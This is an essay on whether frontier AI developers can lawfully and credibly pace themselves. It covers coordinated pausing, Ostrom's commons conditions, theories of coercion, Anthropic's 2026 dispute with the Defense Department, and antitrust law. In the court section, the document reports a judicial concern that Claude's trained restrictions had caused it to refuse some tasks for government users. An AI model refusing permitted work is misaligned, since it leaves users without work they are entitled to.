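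Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes a first step, which binds only the company that makes the promise, from two others, which also bind competitors and depend on governments. In the first step, the company gives up money and confidentiality, which makes its promise credible. For the second, Holland & Knight mention possible limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Some of these agreements might break American antitrust law without government help.

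In the terms of the game, embedded evaluators provide inspection but no fine. That could be enough if developers would hold back once they knew their rivals were doing so. Inspectors on the premises may also be the only way to find out whether rivals are holding back, because from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The New Indian Express compares a speed limit on AI with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance.

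*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would reduce the temptation to race alone. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work and the others pause related work too, so pausing would no longer give a competitor the lead. A company might still keep working, so somebody would have to check that all of them had stopped.

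Amodei's rivals responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access and saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express). Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned against letting a few entities control the technology. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also reshared his proposal that competitors review each other's models before release, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis linked the essay to his plan for a standards body.

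Apart from Altman's promise to match the first step, these endorsements required little of the companies. None of them gave up a planned model merely by agreeing that the industry should slow down. The governments whose help Amodei needed were much less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* interpreted the idea as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, the KU Leuven model leaves very little room for an agreement between them.

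Other critics doubt the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established companies from new ones.

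The game shows why this suspicion is hard to dismiss. Two companies that agree to slow down raise their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each, whether they are preventing disasters or merely avoiding the expense of competing. Their enthusiasm for the agreement is therefore no evidence of which they are doing, and finding out requires looking at how the agreement affects everyone else.

### Could the developers police themselves?

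The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many real communities make rules and watch each other, which Hardin's herdsmen could not do. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Around Valencia, farmers have shared irrigation water for centuries under rules they enforce themselves. Ostrom also studied failures, including Turkish fisheries where fishermen never managed to limit the catch.

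In laboratory experiments that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992, groups did best when they could talk and then choose their own system of fines. Fines without discussion worked badly because players spent so much on punishing each other.

Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. The large AI developers meet some of them.

| Condition | Position of the large AI developers |
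|---|---|
| Clear limits on who belongs | Weak: Chinese developers and new companies can build frontier models without joining |
| Rules that suit the circumstances and share costs fairly | Uncertain: the same test costs a small developer relatively more |
| Members help to make the rules | Met for the companies that found a joint body |
| Monitors who answer to the members, or are members | Partly met through shared and embedded evaluators |
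| Penalties that start small and grow | Largely absent: the Frontier Model Forum cannot fine anyone |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No established forum for disputes about pacing |
| A government that lets members organise | Uncertain, because of antitrust law |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Partly met: company policies, joint bodies and public agencies exist but are poorly connected |

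Frontier developers are few, know each other well, and expect to keep dealing with each other, which should help agreements hold without compulsion. Monitoring is harder than in Törbel, where anyone could count a neighbour's cows. In his review of Amodei's second essay, thezvi observes that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

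The bigger difficulty is that Ostrom chose cases in which users could harm each other but could not do major harm to outsiders. She also excluded groups that controlled enough of a market to act as a cartel. A herdsman who overgrazed the meadow hurt himself and his neighbours, so they had good reason to stop him. Developers may protect each other diligently and still tolerate a danger to outsiders such as hospitals. Her evidence supports self-enforced rules for things like sharing warnings, where the members suffer if the arrangement fails, but it gives much less reason to let developers decide the speed of development.

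### The threat of regulation

Companies may also restrain themselves because they fear a law. Political scientists call this *threat of regulation* the shadow of hierarchy. An arrangement made under it can be voluntary in form even though its members would not have joined without the threat.

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the effect in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Companies first decide how far to clean up voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign would cost 4. If the companies voluntarily provide a benefit of 6, the law would add only 4, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The companies have no reason to provide more. If the campaign cost 9 instead, they could forestall the law with a benefit of only 1.

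The public doesn't lose from the bargain in this simple example. A law worth 10, won through a campaign that costs 4, would leave the public with 6, which is what the companies provide anyway. But this assumes people can see what they are getting. If they mistake a benefit of 2 for one of 6, they will call off a campaign they should have continued.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in American states, using conservation group membership to measure the threat. Companies cut their releases faster in states with higher membership. This fits the model, but membership is an indirect measure, and states with many conservationists may differ from the others in ways that also affect pollution.

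AI legislation had largely stalled by late 2026, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also renewed his June call for a public power to block dangerous models, and he would leave states free to go further and keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A company trying to forestall a law would instead offer something modest and say that it was enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards on the same day.

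The prisoner's dilemma offers one explanation for why a developer would support regulation, since a careful company gains from a law that also binds its rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes a less flattering explanation from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He calls it "regulatory capture": large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small companies cannot. Amodei's principles apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which answers part of the charge but would not help a start-up about to reach it.

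Both explanations could be true of the same company. A company also risks little by asking for a law while Congress is unlikely to pass one. Supporting a specific bill whose penalties would hurt the company would be better evidence that it wants to be bound.

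## When joining is voluntary and when it is coerced

If a developer signs a safety code because it fears a law, whether it has consented depends on the kind of pressure it faced. A promise made at gunpoint is not binding, but a lease is valid even if the tenant signed it because winter was coming. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference between these cases, and American courts have had to draw a similar distinction when officials pressure private companies.

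### Threats, offers and baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test in *Coercion* (1969) that compares a proposal with a *baseline*, the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse for someone than the baseline, while an offer makes agreeing better. A mugger who says "your money or your life" makes a threat, because his victim would otherwise have kept both. A mechanic who won't mend a car for less than £200 makes an offer, because the car was already broken, but he makes a threat if he broke it himself the night before.

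"Expected" can mean what would probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an improvement on what would probably happen, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought that when the two differ, the right baseline is usually the one the person facing the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

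In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if it leaves a person no reasonable alternative and threatens to make her worse off than a *moralised baseline*, which is what she has a right to. A surgeon who won't operate without payment may leave a patient with no reasonable alternative, but he coerces her only if he has a duty to operate for free. A common objection is that this view has odd results for people who deserve what they are threatened with. A justly convicted prisoner has no right to leave his cell, so guards who would stop him at gunpoint apparently don't coerce him into staying.

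Suppose a government tells a developer, "Sign this code or we will legislate." Following the code would cost the company 2, and obeying the law would cost it 5. If the government was going to pass the law anyway, the baseline is a loss of 5 and the code saves the company 3, so the proposal is an offer on Nozick's test. If the government would otherwise have done nothing, the baseline is 0 and refusing now costs the company 5, so the proposal is a threat. The company often can't tell which it is facing, because a bluffing minister will try to sound as determined as a sincere one.

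Under Wertheimer's test, the minister's intentions matter much less. No company has a right to remain unregulated, so the proposal isn't coercive as long as the legislature would be entitled to pass the law. The proposal is coercive if the law would violate the company's rights, or if the law's purpose is to punish one company for refusing.

Other writers think that hard economic pressure is coercive even when nobody's rights are at stake. The economist and lawyer Robert Hale argued in 1923 that an employer coerces workers by withholding wages they need to live, since the law stops them from taking food. On this view, the developer is coerced into signing, just as tenants are coerced into paying rent. Hale thought coercion was everywhere and not always wrong, and that the task was to decide which instances were justified.

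Friedrich Hayek defined coercion much more narrowly. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he argued that a seller coerces buyers only if he controls something indispensable, like the owner of the only spring in a desert. A government that controls access to a large market has that kind of power, although Hayek objected far less to general laws than to orders aimed at one person. David Zimmerman (1981), whose position falls between Hale's and Hayek's, argued that an employer's offer is coercive if the employer also prevents workers from reaching a better alternative. On Zimmerman's view, members of a safety body would coerce a start-up into joining if they had closed off its other routes to customers, but not if customers simply preferred members.

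Wertheimer's test is the most useful of these for judging safety codes. Hale's puts a minister's bill and a mugger's gun in the same category and leaves the difference between them to a later argument about justification. But under Wertheimer's test, a company that signs a code to avoid a stricter law can have bound itself without being coerced, and its signature is still hardly evidence that it thinks the code is any good.

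### Threatening a law and threatening something else

There is a good case that threatening to legislate is ordinary politics. Legislators may regulate a dangerous industry, and it would be strange if they could pass a law but not warn that they were considering one. A company that thinks the proposed rule is foolish can refuse to sign the voluntary agreement and argue against the bill. The government needs a majority to carry out its threat, usually after public debate, and the courts can strike down the law. Refusal is a real option even when legal duties back a code, as Meta showed when it declined to sign the European Union's AI code.

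The objection is that the code goes through none of these procedures. If the company gives in, nobody votes on the text, and there is no hearing where outsiders can speak. The code may contain terms that no legislature would have accepted. A minister may also bluff by threatening a bill he could never get passed, and so obtain what the voters' representatives would have denied him. These objections are serious, but a government can meet most of them by publishing the draft code, inviting comments and letting the legislature see what the code would replace.

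A threat to use an unrelated power is much harder to defend. Suppose an official who approves grid connections for data centres tells a developer that its application will go more smoothly if it signs a safety pledge. The legislature gave him that authority to protect the electricity grid. He is using it to impose a rule on AI that no legislature has considered, and if the developer signs, the matter will probably never reach a judge who could stop him. The developer is entitled to a decision based on the needs of the grid, so under Wertheimer's test the official is also coercing it.

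American land-use law has a similar principle. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beachfront house, and the commission demanded a public path across their beach in return for the permit. The Supreme Court ruled that the condition had to serve the same purpose as the permit restriction, and that this one did not. Applied to AI, this principle would let a government require safety tests for the models it buys, but not make those tests a condition of a company's unrelated export licence.

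It is dangerous for officials to routinely bypass procedure for the sake of safety, because they can use the same power to obtain a bad promise as easily as a good one. In a real emergency, though, an official may be right to use whatever power he has to prevent a disaster.

In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that informal pressure, such as warning letters, speeches and private meetings, can be better than formal rules when an industry is changing quickly. A regulator that writes a binding rule too early may be stuck with a mistake for years, and one that waits may find companies have already built their businesses around a harmful practice. Threats let the regulator influence companies while it is still learning. A company that disagrees can defy the agency and force it to make a formal rule or bring a case, either of which a court can review.

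Jerry Brito replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that companies rarely take this way out because they will need the same agency's approval again next year. They give in, and the agency avoids both public comment and judicial review. Nathan Cortez warned in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that a temporary threat can become a permanent substitute for a rule. He pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, which relied on informal guidance for medical software for decades while the technology changed.

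AI seems to fit Wu's description of an industry in which early rules will often be wrong. His defence is most convincing when an agency makes its threat in public, within its own field, and sets a date by which it will make a rule or drop the matter. It doesn't support an official who borrows a power from another field, because defying the official leads to a dispute about a contract or a licence rather than a better-informed rule about AI.

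### The American test for informal pressure

American courts first dealt with this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), when the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, with letters that thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and the distributor withdrew the books.

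In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power to coerce others into punishing it for its views.

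To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider four factors:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor determines whether pressure is coercive. Officials without formal power can still coerce, as the Rhode Island commission did. Winning a court ruling on coercion can also bring little relief. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

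These are speech cases, which limits how far they apply to safety arrangements. If an official presses a developer to stop criticising the government, or to sign a statement it doesn't believe, the First Amendment is clearly relevant. If the official presses it to delay a launch by two months, the developer may have to argue instead that he exceeded his statutory powers or denied it a fair procedure. That can be difficult while the threat remains informal, because American courts generally review only an agency's final actions.

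### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a government put heavy pressure on a developer in 2026 to drop safety restrictions instead of adopting them. American defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024 under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

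On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

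Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

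Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes.

| Measure | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Held unlawful in California in August |
| Hegseth's order | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Held unlawful in California in August |
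| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Held unlawful in California in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excluded Claude from the department's systems and its contractors' work for it | Upheld in Washington in September; request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary injunction in March. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces her reasoning that the department could stop buying Claude, as Anthropic agreed. The case was about measures that went further, such as a ban that would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no fair chance to respond. She cited *Vullo*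 for the point that pressure on a company's business relationships can violate the First Amendment. But instead of the four factors, she mainly applied the test for retaliation, which is whether protected speech was a substantial motive for the punishment.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict to spare one company a financial loss. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, whereas the statute in the California case requires an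 "adversary". The majority held that using training to build restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive.

The judges also disagreed about why the department acted. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The majority worried that restrictions trained into Claude, which had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, might cause a defence system to fail. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could enforce its two military restrictions only by contract, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. She attributed one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

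Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the ruling would leave contractors to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

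The department has a reasonable argument about authority. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objects to a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and soldiers need to know whether their equipment will work.

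This argument justifies the military buying from another supplier. It would justify more if Anthropic were the only supplier, like the owner of the only spring in Hayek's desert, but Hegseth himself told the company that he had many other suppliers. The department's refusal to buy Claude was not coercive, because Anthropic had no right to have it as a customer. But the order to contractors threatened Anthropic's right to trade with willing customers whose business had nothing to do with the military.

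The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to judge, because it covers only the department's own systems and the work contractors do for it. A customer may reasonably specify which tools its contractors use. But being officially and publicly labelled a security risk does a company more damage than losing a contract. If the company was designated only for being open about what it wouldn't sell, Henderson's objection seems morally right, whatever the statute turns out to mean.

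The dispute also matters for agreements among several developers, because companies that jointly promised not to supply models for autonomous weapons would each know what had happened to Anthropic when it tried this alone. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes seventeen former officials who warned in October, in support of Anthropic, that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

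### The Dumfries House Principles

Developers faced far less pressure to sign the Dumfries House Principles, which came out on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited technology leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland that September to discuss the values that should guide AI. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's chief financial officer among the guests. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic relations, drafted the text. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) reports that governments, universities and civil society organisations also contributed, but that the discussions after the September meeting were confidential.

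LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Under the ten principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should widen access to education and satisfying work. Developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Humans should remain responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or liberty.

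The text sets no test, deadline or penalty, and ABC Color notes that it isn't meant to prescribe a system of regulation. LaCasse points out that it is unclear whether the text binds its signatories at all. Huang had criticised calls for a slowdown, but he could support the text because he already believed that each company should hold back a product until it is safe enough.

Nobody appears to have threatened the companies with consequences if they refused, and the king has no power over their contracts or licences. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who credits the king's ability to bring them together partly to the cachet of Buckingham Palace. Turning down a royal invitation may be embarrassing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in 2027,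 but such a distant hope was not much of a threat to the companies.

The companies signed freely by any of the philosophers' tests, and they gave up very little. The principle about decisions to kill partly overlaps with Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons. Signatories who endorsed the principle as a general statement were given a reception at the palace, while Anthropic's restriction, as a term in a defence contract, led to a government-wide ban.

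### Pressure from private parties

Customers, investors, insurers and employees can also tell a developer to change its conduct or lose their support. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. The employees put real pressure on Google, but it had no right to their labour, so they didn't coerce it in Wertheimer's sense. The same goes for an investor who won't buy shares in a reckless company.

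Insurers can be especially effective because they can inspect as well as refuse. In the nineteenth century, mutual insurers in New England covered factories only if the owners took the fire precautions that the insurers' engineers recommended. An AI insurer could demand outside testing before covering a developer against claims. This would be a normal commercial condition as long as the developer could go elsewhere. If the law required insurance and every insurer required developers to join the same safety body, a developer would have as little choice as under a licence, and the body would need to justify its power as a licensing authority would.

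Sometimes a government is behind the private pressure. After the measures against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These customers had the right to leave, but many were reacting to an official threat. The distributors in *Bantam Books* and the insurers in *Vullo* were in much the same position. So whether pressure is coercive depends on whether a government prompted it, as well as on whether the person applying it was acting within her rights.

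Members of a safety body can apply pressure in more ways than outsiders can. A group that shares jailbreak warnings may reasonably withhold them from a company that refuses to share its own. But some large developers also sell computing power to smaller ones. If one of these developers told a start-up to accept the group's safety rules or lose its servers, it would be using a power unrelated to the group's work, much as a government might.

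The law may not help the start-up. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel* (2021), a small British travel agency depended almost entirely on selling one airline's tickets. The airline cut the agency's ticket allocation and offered a new contract only if the agency gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The UK Supreme Court held that this was not duress, because the airline was entitled to cut the allocation and genuinely believed it didn't owe the money. A safety body that cares about real consent would need a stricter rule of its own, such as a ban on using members' supply contracts to enforce its decisions.

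### The cost of leaving

A company may join a safety body freely and later find that leaving has become too costly. Suppose membership brings the company benefits worth 5 a year and costs it 3 in fees and restrictions. If leaving is free, the body can raise the cost of membership to almost 5 without losing the company. Now suppose customers start to treat leaving as a sign that a company has something to hide, so that leaving would cost it another 10 a year. The body could then raise the annual cost of membership to almost 15 and the company would still stay, although it would not have joined on those terms.

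Leaving can also be too easy. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050. In 2022 a group of Republican state attorneys general began investigating six large American banks over their membership. All six left within about five weeks around the turn of 2025, and the alliance closed in October 2025. The investigations may not have been the main reason, since Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. But the departures show how quickly a voluntary arrangement can collapse when membership becomes a political liability and members can leave with little penalty.

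To stop a company from leaving before a bad test result, an AI safety body could require several months' notice and publish the results of any test that began before the company gave notice. In return, the body could let members leave without penalty whenever it adds a major new duty.

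## Agreements among competitors and their effect on outsiders

A *cartel* is a group of competing companies that agree to compete less, usually by charging more or producing less than each would on its own. If all the bakers in a town agree to stop baking at noon, they work shorter days, but their customers get less bread and pay more for it.

A pacing agreement among AI developers has the same form. Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion on every new model and release one every six months. If they agree to release one a year instead, each saves $2 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other. They keep most of that saving whether or not they use the extra six months for safety tests.

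Competition law therefore doesn't let developers decide for themselves whether such a restriction is worth what it costs everyone else.

### How American law would treat a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw almost any contract, since a mill that promises its flour to one bakery can't sell the same flour to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and a court considers a case in three steps.

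The plaintiff first has to prove an agreement. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed a training run by six weeks because of its own worries about security, so Section 1 does not apply to that decision. It would not apply even if Google noticed the delay and decided to wait too. But an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked each for the same restrictions. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that they had discussed it with each other.

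Next, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement restrains competition. A shared list of jailbreaks barely restrains it, because each developer still decides what to release and when. An agreement to postpone releases limits output, and a cap on the computing power used for training limits innovation.

The court then decides how closely to examine the restraint, and this often settles the case. Under the *per se rule*, courts condemn some agreements without asking about their effects, because they are reliably harmful. The rule covers price fixing, dividing up customers and "naked" limits on output, which do nothing except restrict competition. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court put in this category.

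Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The companies can then answer that it also had benefits, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved those benefits with a milder restriction.

Suppose five developers build a joint testing laboratory and agree not to release a model until the laboratory has examined it. The delay is part of a real project, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If the same five merely agreed to release nothing before March, a court would be much more likely to hold the agreement illegal per se.

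Even under the rule of reason, developers may struggle to get a court to count the safety benefits of their agreement. If tests make customers more willing to buy AI, the market grows, and a court can count that in the agreement's favour. But the main purpose of pacing is to protect people who may never buy a model, such as patients in a hospital that attackers could shut down, and American antitrust law has no obvious way to count the benefit to them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety arguments tend to fare badly in this kind of analysis.

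### Article 101 in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to pace AI development could easily limit production, technical development and investment. The ban also covers decisions by trade associations and *concerted practices*, in which companies coordinate without reaching a definite agreement. It applies to American developers if their agreement affects the European market.

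The European Commission enforces the ban along with national authorities. If an agreement's *object* is to restrict competition, the Commission can condemn it without proving any effects, which is similar to the per se rule. Otherwise the Commission has to show that the agreement restricts competition or is likely to.

Unlike American law, the treaty gives companies a written exception. They have to prove four things:

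- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies still compete over a substantial part of the market.

The second condition may be easier for AI developers to meet than it looks. In guidelines from 2023, the Commission accepted that consumers can share in a benefit to society, such as cleaner air, if the people who pay for it are largely the same people who enjoy it. Many chatbot subscribers also depend on hospitals and power companies, so protecting those services from cyberattacks might count. However, the Commission was writing about sustainability agreements and might not apply the same reasoning to AI. A pause by every large developer would also have trouble meeting the fourth condition. The companies would have to assess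 all this themselves and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover if they got it wrong.

### When safety and technical cooperation went wrong

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society's code of ethics barred engineers from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot defend a restriction on the ground that competition itself is unreasonable, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It therefore did not examine whether price competition made engineering less safe.

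This is a serious problem for a private pacing agreement, whose supporters argue that competition is making AI dangerous. Developers could more easily defend an agreement that helped customers compare products, such as one to publish every model's results on the same safety tests.

Cooperation on technology can also make companies less careful. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over a joint research programme on pollution controls. The companies shared their patents, but the government alleged that since 1953 they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment, and to install it only when all of them were ready. They settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegation. An AI consortium that shares safety research can avoid the same suspicion by letting any member introduce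 a new safeguard before the others do.

The European Commission found a similar agreement in 2021. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should travel between refills. They assured each other that none of them would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck.

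For AI bodies, this case shows why it matters so much whether an agreed standard is a minimum or a maximum. If developers agree to test every model for at least two weeks, a cautious company can still test for six and advertise the fact. But if they agree that nobody will test for more than two weeks, customers lose the chance to buy from a more careful company.

Established companies can also use a safety body against a newcomer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a boiler code, which most American states had adopted by the time a small company called Hydrolevel introduced a new device for shutting off a boiler that was running out of water. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the chairman helped word a letter asking the society about devices of that type.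 The chairman then drafted the society's reply, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for an antitrust scheme by its volunteer officials because they had acted with its apparent authority, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. An AI testing body would run the same risk if it let an engineer from a member company write an official opinion on a start-up's model. The body should have its own staff write these opinions, and require experts to withdraw from cases that involve their employer or its competitors.

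*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the open manipulation of a vote. The National Fire Protection Association was deciding whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. Manufacturers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, spending over $100,000 on fees and travel. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

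The steel companies argued that their conduct was lobbying, which antitrust law protects, because governments routinely turned the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests in the result. The Court did accept that private safety standards can help competition if the procedure keeps interested members from biasing them. AI developers could not assume that their conduct inside a standards body was protected merely because a legislature was likely to adopt its standards. Admitting anyone who paid would not be enough to prevent bias, because the largest company could then buy the most votes.

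### Lawful ways to cooperate

American companies have several ways to reduce the legal risk of working together, but none was designed for a joint slowdown.

One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government within 90 days of agreeing on a project also face smaller damages. Antitrust law normally triples a plaintiff's proven loss, but a registered project would owe only the loss itself. A joint laboratory for testing models could qualify, but an agreement to delay releases probably would not, because it isn't research and the protection covers only disclosed activities. Just Security adds that researchers who need to warn each other quickly will often have no formal contract to register.

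In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards, provided that their procedures are open, balance interests and allow appeals. But this protection does not cover the companies that take part in developing the standards. An AI standards body could therefore owe single damages while its members still faced triple damages for the same standard.

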